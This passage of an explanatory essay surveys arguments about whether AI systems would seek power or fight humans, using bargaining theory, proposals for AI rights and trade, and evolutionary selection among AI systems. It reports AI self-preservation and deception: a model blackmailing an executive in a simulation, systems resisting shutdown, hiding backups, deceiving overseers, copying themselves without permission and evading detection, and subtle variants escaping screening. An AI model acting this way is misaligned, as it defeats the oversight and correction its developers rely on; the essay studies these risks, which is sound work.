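Thorstad accepts that AI systems may sometimes want power, but he denies that the usual arguments show they will want enough of it to cause a catastrophe. One common argument starts from *misalignment*, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, he notes, but it wouldn't overthrow humanity to get more tea. A catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment or values something else so highly that it outweighs that concern. In the coffee formula, either *d* is much too small or *V* is enormous.

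Researchers have found agents that learned the wrong thing. In one of Thorstad's examples, developers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, then destroyed the forest when it moved to a new place. But these were simple systems, and Thorstad doubts that systems trained on vast amounts of human writing would make such crude mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

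The test shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan. It is much weaker evidence of what a system would do with real tools and a reward for success because, according to the orthogonality thesis, an agent can understand a moral objection without caring about it. In the office simulation, Claude blackmailed an executive even though it could surely have explained why blackmail is wrong. Thorstad's argument, like Heylighen's about plausible text, is more persuasive about bizarre plans than about ordinary shortcuts.

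Turner and colleagues argue that optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, and conjecture that such agents would also take resources at others' expense. Thorstad replies that resisting shutdown falls far short of seeking control of humanity. A system might hide a backup copy of itself and otherwise leave everyone in peace. Whether it would go further depends on what its goal requires and how much it cares about the people in its way. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of states, which seek power but don't necessarily obliterate all their competitors, partly because they may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

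Defenders of the strongest claim can reply that a superintelligent system could seize power easily. The obstacles that stop most people, such as effort, the risk of failure and the police, might hardly matter to it. Gallow objects that something is a drawback only if the agent doesn't want it, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. He is right about moral drawbacks, since a machine that hates hurting people will still hate it when it is stronger. But greater ability reduces the chance of failure, whatever the agent wants. If its scruples are weak and only the risk of failure holds it back, becoming more capable could be enough to make it dangerous.

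So the strongest claim requires an agent with dangerously weak scruples, a goal that benefits from enormous power, and a realistic chance of getting that power. Nobody has shown that these conditions will usually occur together, and Gallow argues that the evidence doesn't justify calling catastrophe the "default outcome". Catastrophe is still a serious possibility, because one sufficiently powerful system might be enough to cause it. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power is more than enough to worry about.

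An agent can do less severe harm without seeking control over anything beyond its task. For example, a system managing a city's water could cut off a poor district to meet its target for the rest of the city.

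## Would rational agents without drives still fight?

Agents can do harm without an opponent, as when a water system cuts off a poor district, but they can also do harm by fighting one another. In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account of why agents would fight. He argued that people with no government over them quarrel for three reasons. They attack for gain, to take what others have; for safety, because others might attack them first; and for reputation, so that others will respect them.

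An agent without evolved drives could still fight for gain or safety. A machine that needs electricity could seize a power station, and a machine that expects an attack could strike first. Hobbes thought people would also fight for reputation, even over a smile or a difference of opinion if they took it as a slight. But a calm agent would care about its reputation only as a way to deter attacks.

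These causes explain why an agent might want to fight, but not why two calm agents would fail to settle. Two farmers who want the same stream both know that a fight could destroy a barn or break an arm. If they can predict roughly how the fight would end, they could at once divide the water to match that outcome, without the damage.

### Why fighting is a puzzle

Hobbes blamed war on the lack of a government strong enough to punish attackers, and many scholars explain war between states in the same way. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) objects that this explains why nothing stops states from fighting, but not why they would choose a damaging fight over a deal that both would prefer. He sets aside irrational leaders, and leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. The states in his model reason correctly, suffer the harm of their own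 wars and feel no anger, which makes the model a good test of whether minds without drives would still fight.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and fighting costs A *a* and B *b*. Fighting is therefore worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Both prefer a deal to a fight if A's share is between

*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*

The deals between these limits make up the *bargaining range*. Its width is *a* + *b*, so some deal is better for both sides than fighting whenever fighting would use up or destroy anything of value.

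For example, suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.2 by fighting. A expects 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 from a fight, so it prefers any share larger than 0.4. B expects 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so it prefers any split that gives A less than 0.8. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.8 to fighting.

Evolved drives can raise or lower these costs. If hatred made hurting the other side worth 0.3 to each, each side's net cost of fighting would be −0.1. A would then demand at least 0.7, B would offer at most 0.5, and they would fight. Removing the hatred would restore peace. But a soldier's fear of death raises the cost of fighting, so removing that fear would narrow the range of deals both sides would accept.

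Fearon's result also requires that the agents don't seek out risk and can divide the prize. A machine might fail the first condition. If its goal requires every computer in a data centre, half of them may be worth nothing to it, and it could prefer a risky fight for all of them. Fearon thinks states can usually get around an indivisible prize by paying compensation or by drawing lots, which Mafia bosses have apparently used to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem. This makes sense, because a lottery keeps the peace only if the loser accepts the result.

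### When the two sides expect different results

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might fail to reach a deal. One is that each side has private information about its own strength or determination, and an incentive to misrepresent it.

Backups could make this problem much worse. An agent that can restore itself from a copy loses less in a fight, so suppose each side's loss from fighting falls from 0.2 to 0.02. The bargaining range shrinks to 0.58–0.62, which still allows a deal if both sides know that A's chance of winning is 0.6. But suppose B wrongly thinks it is 0.5.

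| Cost of fighting to each side | Least A accepts | Most B offers if it knows A's chance | Most B offers if it thinks A's chance is 0.5 | Result of B's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 | A deal is still possible |
| 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.52 | War |

B makes the same mistake in both rows, but a deal is still possible in the first because fighting costs more there. A deal is possible only if the gap between the two sides' estimates of A's chance of winning is no larger than their combined costs of fighting. Here the gap is 0.1, and the combined costs are 0.4 in the first row and 0.04 in the second.

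Even if each war did less damage to the machines, more frequent wars could still kill people living near the data centres, who have no backups. The machines would consider only their own losses unless they cared about these people or somebody made them compensate for the harm. Backups also don't protect an agent's hardware, so a war over computers could still destroy expensive equipment.

Rational agents could in principle correct B's mistake by talking, but Fearon explains why talk may not be enough. Suppose A has a secret weapon. If A describes it, B may find a defence. If A just says that it is strong, B has little reason to believe the claim, because a weak agent would say the same to get a better deal. A might then have to take steps towards war to prove its strength.

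One common explanation of mistakes like B's does involve drives. Fearon notes that the historian Geoffrey Blainey attributed false optimism before wars largely to moods with no basis in fact. Calm agents with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so they would avoid wars that begin with patriotic overconfidence, but not wars that begin because each side knows something the other doesn't.

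### When neither side can rely on a promise

Fearon's other reason is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one side will later have reason to break it. This can cause a war even if both sides know everything about each other.

Suppose the prize now yields 1 in each of ten periods, and the winner of a war keeps it for all remaining periods. A war reduces each side's total payoff by 0.2. A's chance of winning is 0.6 in the first period but will rise to 0.9 from the second, perhaps because A is building a better army. From then on, A also makes the offers, and B can either accept or fight. For simplicity, all periods count equally.

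If B fights now, it expects

0.4 × 10 − 0.2 = 3.8

If B waits, the most A can give it in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. A war in the second period would give B an expected payoff of only 0.1 × 9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so A has no reason to offer B more than 0.7 in total over the remaining nine periods. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.7 to B, so B attacks.

Both sides would do better than they expect to do in a war if they split the prize 6 to 4 in every period. A would get 6 instead of 5.8, and B would get 4 instead of 3.8. A might sincerely offer this deal in the first period. But from the second period, keeping the promise would mean giving B 3.6 when 0.7 would be enough to prevent a war, so A would have a reason to break it. B can work this out in advance, so it attacks, even though it doesn't hate A or misjudge A's strength.

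In this example, B attacks if A's chance jumps above two thirds, even if it doesn't reach 0.9. If the rise is gradual, though, A can compensate B for waiting. In the table, A's chance still reaches 0.9, but in four steps.

| Period | A's chance of winning | What B expects from fighting | Most that B can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 3.80 | 3.86 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 2.86 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 1.88 | 1.92 |
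| 4 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.30 |

The last column adds the whole prize for one period to what B could expect from fighting in the next. B now does better by waiting in every period, because it never loses more strength in one step than A can compensate it for. A has to give up nearly the whole prize at first, but still does better overall than by fighting. A rival's sudden growth is therefore much more dangerous than slow growth to the same level.

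The declining side could also be a human state. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an online essay, applies Fearon's argument to states whose rival is about to build a superintelligent system. It concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

### What being digital changes

Digital agents might be able to read one another's code, bind themselves to promises, act very quickly and copy themselves. Readable code and binding promises could make war much less likely. Speed mostly makes war more likely, while copying can raise or lower the risk.

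Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that two selfish players can cooperate even if they meet only once and can't retaliate later. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, both would cheat. But suppose each player submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. A submits a program that cooperates if the other code is identical to its own and cheats otherwise. If B submits the same program, both get 3 points. If B submits any other, A's program cheats and B gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, which makes this a *program equilibrium*.

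This program is fragile, because a single extra space in B's code would make A's program cheat. A better one would check whether the other program will cooperate, however its author wrote it. But modern AI systems are much harder to read than a short program, and *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) notes that people have relatively little insight into how such systems will achieve their goals. Somebody could test a copy, but it might behave differently in a real crisis. An agent could also show its rival one program and run another, so both sides would need a way to verify what is running. And an agent that lets a rival read its code may reveal its weaknesses along with its good intentions.

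Binding promises would prevent the attack in the ten-period example. If A could permanently alter itself so that it always left B 40% of the prize, and B could verify this, B would have no reason to attack. But the same ability can cause a war if both sides use it to lock in greedy demands.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, an online essay published in 2026, adapts Tennenholtz's idea to examine this danger. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, first choose the programs that will bargain for them and then verify each other's choice. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in. Otherwise, it would insist on at least 50% and fight if Bob's program didn't agree. If Bob has already committed to demanding 70%, their demands are incompatible and they fight. Each has a reason to commit first, since a rival who sees the commitment may give way. Each may also refuse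 to look at the other's commitments, so that the other gains nothing by committing early. If both refuse, they may discover too late that their demands are incompatible.

The essay assumes that every promise is credible and that neither side has private information, so its agents can end up fighting without either of Fearon's two problems. However, it doesn't estimate how often this would happen. A commenter on the essay suggested a milder kind of commitment, in which each side responds to an excessive demand by destroying only part of the other's share. In his example, both sides insist on 51% of the prize and each ends up with 47%, so they lose 6% instead of fighting over all of it.

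Fast attacks can also prevent a deal by giving an advantage to whoever strikes first. Suppose two equally strong agents dispute a prize worth 1. Each loses 0.2 by fighting, whether it wins or not, and whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.8. Each can then expect 0.6 from striking first, and the prize can't be divided to give both that much. No deal will satisfy both if the first attacker's chance of winning exceeds 0.5 by more than the loss from fighting. If that loss fell to 0.02, even a chance of 0.53 would be too high. Fast attacks also leave less time to notice a false alarm. Goldstein points out that AI systems may force people to decide quickly, and that people make more errors when they do.

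An agent with copies in several places is hard to destroy all at once, so an attacker gains less by striking first. If the agent expects to survive an attack, it also has less reason to start one for safety. Copies can also avoid fighting each other. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that millions of copies with identical goals, if they can coordinate, are best described as a single decision-maker. This assumes that the copies want the same result, such as a cure for a disease, regardless of which copy produces it. If each copy wanted the computer for itself, they would be rivals despite having the same kind of goal.

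Copying threatens bargaining mainly because it can make an agent much stronger very quickly. A country needs almost two decades to raise a new generation of soldiers, whereas an AI system with enough computers could double its workforce in an afternoon. Rivals would then face a sudden jump in strength, as in the ten-period example, rather than the gradual rise in the table.

### Would humans and AI systems go to war?

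Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, uses Fearon's model to ask whether AI systems and humanity would fight. He considers systems that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. He excludes dramatically stronger systems because the model doesn't apply to such one-sided conflicts. The AI side could be one system, many copies of it or different systems bound by an agreement. It wouldn't need a government, because it could fight a civil war inside an existing state.

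He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of victory, and there would be no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from. The two sides might also analyse the same evidence differently. People who think of AI as a docile servant may put their own chance of winning at 100% and so see no reason to bargain.

Goldstein also expects commitment problems, because AI may improve quickly and unpredictably, especially if AI systems help to design their successors. Some bargains would also change the balance of power. An AI system that agreed to let people install an off switch would weaken its position in every later negotiation, as would people who agreed to let it improve itself. Compromise is therefore difficult, since even a small concession makes the next one harder to refuse.

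Goldstein adds a reason why a war might escalate. Enemies sometimes limit their wars without a formal agreement by relying on obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and ordinary weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called these *focal points*. Goldstein represents the choice with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, each side prefers restraint if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show restraint too.

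Restraint in war works best when each side has something similar to lose. A human army can spare enemy civilians in the hope that the enemy will do the same. AI systems might have no civilians, and their data centres may stand inside human cities, so people might be unable to attack them without killing their own civilians.

Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and including AI systems in democratic institutions. He also suggests giving AI a physical territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. The limit on growth follows most directly from the model, because it turns a sudden jump in capabilities into a gradual rise. He also proposes making AI systems more like humans. This might help the two sides understand each other, but it could also give machines some of the drives whose absence was supposed to make them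 peaceful.

All this depends on AIs having goals that seriously conflict with human ones and enough power to fight for them. Goldstein expects such goals because of misalignment and instrumental convergence, but he doesn't estimate how likely war is. His conclusion is best read as a claim that the ordinary causes of peace might fail between humans and machines, even if both act rationally.

### Trade as a way out

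Salib and Goldstein think current law would make such a conflict more likely because it treats an AI system as its owner's property. They argue that a company would want to replace a system that shared 40% of the company's goals with one that shared 80%. The first system would have the same reason to resist as the coffee robot. If it resisted, the police and the government would help the company, so the AI could come to see people in general as a threat, although only the company would gain from replacing it.

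They model this as a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AI. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. An "attack" includes people shutting down or retraining the AI.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off. They also don't think a right not to be switched off would reliably prevent conflict. People couldn't credibly promise to respect that right as AI became more powerful, and the right would benefit the AI only by taking something from its owner.

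They propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. No court could enforce a contract in which humans and AI promised not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But courts could enforce millions of small bargains. For example, people might give an AI system computing time for its own projects in return for a cancer treatment. Both sides would benefit from each bargain and would lose the future benefits if they went to war.

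With their payoffs, a lone attacker gets 2,000 more than it would from peace, so if this trade added more than 2,000 to each side's payoff from peace, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking, getting 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade can give both sides a reason to keep an existing peace, but on these numbers it doesn't remove the risk that one side attacks because it fears the other will.

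Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the payoffs and that contracts would not prevent every catastrophe. Trade also requires people to have something to sell. They argue that people could remain useful even if AI became better at every task, because AI might gain more by concentrating on its most valuable work and leaving other work to humans. This standard argument about trade between unequal partners does not guarantee that human work would be worth more to a very powerful AI than the land and electricity people use. The proposal would also let AI systems own property, which would give those with bad goals more resources to pursue them.

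### Does conflict lead to destruction?

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that powerful AI systems will probably have goals that conflict with ours and reasons to seek power. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc replies that this doesn't by itself show that catastrophe will follow. He compares AI systems to nation-states, which also favour some people over others, plan for the long term and come into conflict. Svarc argues that these facts alone don't show that states will destroy humanity, and that anyone predicting this would need to describe a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the kind of leader who might use them.

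He also objects, much as Thorstad does, that instrumental convergence doesn't show how much power a system would seek. He adds that advanced systems may have many goals, which might include avoiding violence or deferring to people.

Svarc's objection is sound against anyone who thinks conflicting goals are enough to predict catastrophe. Goldstein's work on bargaining partly answers it, because private information and broken promises are the kind of mechanism Svarc asks for. They explain how two sides could fight even when a deal would be better for both, but they don't show that the fight would end in extinction.

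The comparison with states is also less comforting if the question is whether machines would be less destructive than people. States have not destroyed humanity, but they killed tens of millions in two world wars.

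## Would selection among AI systems bring selfish drives back?

LeCun and Zador expect machines to have no wish to dominate, partly because AI systems never went through natural selection. But if AI systems copied themselves, varied and competed, selection might give them drives much like those of animals. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry says he thinks instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions. He finds it strange that pessimists rely on it so heavily when natural selection is known to produce selfish and aggressive creatures.

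### What natural selection requires

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
2. Inheritance: descendants tend to resemble the members they came from.
3. Differing success: some kinds survive and multiply more than others.

If all three hold, the kinds that multiply faster become more common. None of the conditions requires cells or genes. Chain letters, for example, meet all three. People make small changes when they copy the letters but keep most of the wording, and they pass on letters that threaten bad luck more often than letters that don't. Threatening letters therefore become more common, even though letters have no desires.

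Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that biologists accepted Darwin's theory decades before they understood the role of DNA. He also argues that inheritance doesn't require anything like birth. A company that trains a new model from scratch may still reuse the design and data of its last one, so the new model will resemble the old one.

### Parasites made of code

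The biologist Thomas Ray observed in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) that biology had studied only one example of life, the life on Earth. He made another in a computer simulation called Tierra, which contained short programs that copied themselves. Random errors changed some of them, and when the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted old or defective programs to make room. The programs competed for processor time and memory, which Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* compares to an organism's energy and the material of its body.

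Parasitic programs soon evolved. A program in such a world can use its neighbour's copying instructions instead of carrying its own, so it has less to copy. Programs immune to the parasites then became more common.

Nobody had asked for Tierra's parasites, which weren't agents and had no hunger, fear or plans. Selection can evidently produce exploitation without living tissue or feelings. But *Digital Darwinism* (1992), an article in the University of Delaware's magazine *Messenger*, reported that Tierra's programs evolved into good neighbours as well as cheaters and freeloaders. Tierra also differs from the AI industry in an important way, because its programs had nothing to do except copy themselves, whereas a commercial AI system spreads only if somebody wants what it does.

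### Why competition might favour selfish AI

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition will make this difference less important than it looks. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

He expects companies and armies to hand over more and more decisions to AI because their rivals do. Once a system has worked for months without needing correction, he predicts, checking it will seem like a waste of money, and its owners will eventually give it open-ended goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire.

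The owners will also give their agents different rules. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when the likely profit exceeds the likely fine. If that happens often enough, the second company grows and others copy its agent. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, because customers can go to a less careful one. Hendrycks thinks that once AI systems design their successors, people will lose much of their influence over what those successors are like.

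The argument depends on lawbreaking being profitable. With good policing and heavy fines, the law-abiding agent would do better, because its owner wouldn't lose money on crimes that had looked profitable.

Hendrycks also uses the word "selfish" very broadly, to cover any behaviour that helps an agent spread its own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. Male lions are selfish in this sense when they kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. An AI system that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense too. Losing a job can be very bad, but it is much less bad than having one's young killed. Even if selection favours AI that is selfish in this sense, Hendrycks needs further reasons to think it will favour destructive AI. He offers some, such as the advantage a system gains by deceiving people who might switch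 it off, but these work only if people fail to notice and remove the deceivers.

### Selection by people

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. The conditions cover both blind selection in the wild and deliberate breeding, while his gloomy prediction relies on what blind selection usually produces.

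Dogs vary, inherit traits from their parents and differ in how many puppies they have, so they meet all three conditions. But for many breeds, people chose gentle and obedient dogs as the parents. Dogs that attacked people often died or never had puppies, so selection of this kind can be ruthless and still produce gentle animals.

Biologists usually call an animal *domesticated* if people control its reproduction, and *feral* if it escapes and regains that control. *Domesticated AI* is AI whose copying and selection people control, and *feral AI* copies itself outside such control. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI has so far been domesticated. People decide which systems to build, release and withdraw, so GPT-5 didn't arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. People also have good reason to get rid of systems that seem deceitful or hungry for power.

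Commercial competition doesn't necessarily make an industry less safe. Airlines have competed for decades while flying has become much safer. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, costly legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken its safety standards.

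But aviation is a favourable comparison, because passengers themselves die in crashes and will pay to avoid them. A company that buys an AI agent to win contracts might profit when the agent lies to competitors or customers. Market pressure alone mainly discourages harm to the buyer. Preventing harm to anyone else requires laws, as with nuclear power, and Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than reactors. It has far more uses and ways to fail, and its developers often can't explain how it works.

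### How much screening is enough?

Selection by people can outweigh a variant's advantage in spreading. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in every 1,000 copies of an AI system is a variant that promotes itself, perhaps by recommending itself whenever users ask which system to buy. This makes it multiply 5% faster in each generation than the ordinary version.

At first there are 999 ordinary copies for every self-promoting one. The self-promoting copies make up half of the total after *n* generations, where 1.05ⁿ = 999, so *n* is about 142.

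Now suppose that people screen the copies in each generation and remove a share *s* of the self-promoting ones, without removing any ordinary ones. Compared with the ordinary version, the variant then multiplies each generation by

1.05 × (1 − *s*)

It spreads if this is above 1 and declines if it is below 1. The break-even rate is 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%.

| Share of the variant's copies removed each generation | Growth relative to the ordinary version | Result |
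|---|---|---|
| None | × 1.05 | Half of all copies after about 142 generations |
| 4% | × 1.008 | Half of all copies after about 867 generations |
| 4.8% | × 1.00 | Stays at about 0.1% |
| 10% | × 0.945 | The variant's share halves about every 12 generations |

People can therefore eliminate the variant even if they miss nine in ten of its copies each time, but removing slightly too few only delays its spread.

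How much a delay helps depends on the length of a generation. If a new model appears every six months, 142 generations take 71 years, which gives people plenty of time to notice the problem, but if programs copy themselves every hour, 142 generations take six days. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which models different kinds of evolution in AI, also finds that natural selection can be extremely slow when the favoured kind starts out rare.

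### How breeding can go wrong

Boudry and Friederich stress that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. These systems could be very destructive even if every copy obeyed human orders perfectly and had no selfish drives.

Breeders can also fail to get what they want. In Boudry and Friederich's example, farmers who bred potatoes without understanding genetics sometimes got poisonous ones. AI developers face a further problem, because a capable system may understand what they are selecting for. A system that wanted to survive might hide this wish so that the developers would keep the system.

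Boudry and Friederich reply that the argument is nearly circular, since a system must already be selfish to have a selfish reason to hide anything. They add that for natural selection to be the cause, the deception would have to build up over many generations without an effective response from the designers. This is a good reply to the claim that selection will create selfishness in domesticated AI from nothing. But instrumental convergence or a training fault could produce the first system that acts to keep itself running. Selection could then make the problem worse merely by removing such systems too rarely, as with 4% screening in the example.

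The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI scientist Luc Steels think breeding is more likely to fail than Boudry and Friederich suggest. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), they warn that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish domesticated from feral AI much as Boudry and Friederich do, but call the two cases "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios.

Boudry objected that they overstated how close this was. *Reply to Boudry* (2026) answers that breeders of complex AI will inevitably judge it by its behaviour, which limits their ability to find rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responded that people bred dogs this way for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. He is right that people can breed tame animals without understanding how they work. But a puppy can't recognise a test and behave well just until the test ends, and no single dog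 could cause a catastrophe.

HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of the research from Szathmáry's institute, gives a stronger reason to doubt the comparison with breeding. Farmers selected animals for traits, such as thicker wool, that didn't make them harder to control. AI developers select for intelligence, which can make a system better at deceiving people and escaping, even if the developer only wants it to be more useful.

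Imperfect control can also favor AI systems that evade it, as pesticides favor resistant insects. Suppose that in the example people remove 10% of the self-promoting copies each generation, but a few copies promote themselves so subtly that people catch only 3% of them. The obvious copies decline, while the subtle ones grow by nearly 2% a generation relative to the ordinary version. Screening that works against the obvious copies can therefore leave a population that is harder to screen, so developers would have to keep improving their tests.

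Both sides agree that feral AI would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich expect systems that competed for survival and reproduction over many generations to develop animal-like aims and to resist people who tried to switch them off. Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves, though he is somewhat reassured that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become less deadly. This comparison would apply only while feral AI needed people, for example to run power stations. If it could get electricity and computers by itself, killing people would no longer deprive it of a host. According to HUN-REN's account, an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later take resources that people need to survive.

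Highly intelligent systems that escaped might not evolve blindly for long. Boudry and Friederich think such systems could plan their own improvements, just as people now redesign crops. Natural selection would then matter less, and the systems' existing goals would matter more.

### Who does the selecting in 2026?

For now, AI systems are more like domesticated animals than feral ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that choices by developers, consumers and regulators influence which models people use, copy or ban. But many people make these choices, and none of them oversees the result. Darwin distinguished deliberate breeding from "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best and gradually change the breed without meaning to. The AI market probably involves a good deal of both.

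In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested what unintended effects a market can have. Each run began with 20 agents that used the same version of Anthropic's Claude and differed only in their standing instructions. For 25 rounds, the agents did arithmetic with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent that had an altered copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents.

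One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for every token, or fragment of a word, that an agent wrote. A third version used no money and replaced two agents at random each round, to test how much rewriting the instructions would change the agents without selection.

| What the market charged for | Correct answers, first and last round | Average tokens used, first and last round |
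|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Nothing (random replacement) | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

In the second market, agents came to write less and became bad at arithmetic as a result. At the start, an agent that wrote 310 tokens lost 210 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Agents whose instructions led them to write less lasted longer, but they skipped the working they needed to get the answer right. In eight of this market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. When agents were replaced at random, accuracy did not change by a statistically significant amount and if anything rose, so rewriting the instructions is unlikely to explain the collapse in accuracy.

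The agents couldn't have planned any of this. They had no memory or feedback, and nobody told them what the market paid for or that they could go bankrupt.

Getting arithmetic wrong is not selfish, and Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately chose a task in which accuracy was known to depend on writing out the working. Real customers would also notice if nine answers in ten were wrong. But they are much less likely to notice that an agent has stopped checking whether its actions could hurt someone else. If those checks cost money and nobody pays for them, competition could eliminate them in the same way. The experiment supports Hendrycks's argument in part, because it suggests that competition can remove good behaviour without anyone choosing to, but it provides no evidence that competition produces a wish to survive or to rule.

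AI systems may increasingly do some of the selecting. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes training methods in which a model's own judgments help decide which version to keep. A biased judge can repeatedly favour the wrong versions, and their descendants may inherit unsafe tendencies. For example, a research agent might come to prefer producing publishable results to checking whether earlier ones were true. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* warns that systems able to direct their own evolution may more quickly reach the behaviour a mistaken objective favours, without correcting the objective. It recommends independent scrutiny of the criteria and broader tests before anyone uses the improved systems widely. In Boudry and Friederich's terms, such selection wouldn't be blind, but people wouldn't fully control the breeding.

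The clearest route to feral AI would be for systems to copy themselves without permission. Müller and colleagues state that current systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers. They cite papers from 2025 and 2026 for these claims, and acknowledge that this ability isn't yet a result of evolution.

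AI systems would need to do more than copy themselves to undergo natural selection in the wild. The copies would need computers to run on, which somebody normally pays for and monitors. They would also have to differ in ways that their own copies inherited, and survive long enough for the more successful kinds to spread. A reader of Boudry's essay argued that the attack on Hugging Face had already erased the boundary between domesticated and feral AI, because OpenAI's agents operated over a weekend without human help and set up many short-lived workspaces to avoid detection. By that description, people lost control of the agents for a time, but that doesn't show the agents were evolving. The escape would change later generations only if they inherited something from the agents that escaped.

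Boudry's view that AI remains domesticated therefore seems right for 2026, though AI's ability to copy itself removes one obstacle to its becoming feral. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't do much with the distinction between breeder and ecosystem conditions until they can measure it. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve, as well as testing what the model can do. A model that can't copy itself might still evolve if the software around it saves its most successful instructions and starts new agents with altered versions of them, as the researchers did in the arithmetic market.

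## What do artificial agents do when they compete in experiments?

Agents in the arithmetic market competed without interacting directly. Other researchers have let artificial agents interact directly and given them ways to harm one another, or something valuable that they could share or ruin. Some of these agents learned only from the points they won in a game, while others were language models trained on text that includes a great deal about how people fight.

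### Apples and wolves

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) ran an early experiment with competing agents at the AI company DeepMind, described in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In their game Gathering, two agents move around a grid picking apples. Each apple earns a point and grows back after a set time. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, so an agent benefits only by collecting more apples while the rival is gone.

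The agents began with random moves and learned by trial and error over 40 million steps. Each used a small neural network to estimate how many points an action would eventually bring. Each treated the other as part of its surroundings and did not reason about what the other was learning.

Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often the agents fired while both were in the game. Agents learned to fire often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit kept the rival out for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful and absences short. An example with invented figures shows why. Two agents together pick 20 apples in 100 steps and share them equally, and the shooter could pick 2 apples in the time it spends aiming at the rival. If the rival then misses 50 steps, the shooter picks 10 apples instead of 5, for a net gain of 3. If the rival misses only 10 steps, the shooter picks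 1 extra apple, for a net loss of 1. When apples grow back faster than both agents can pick them, the shooter gains nothing by removing the rival.

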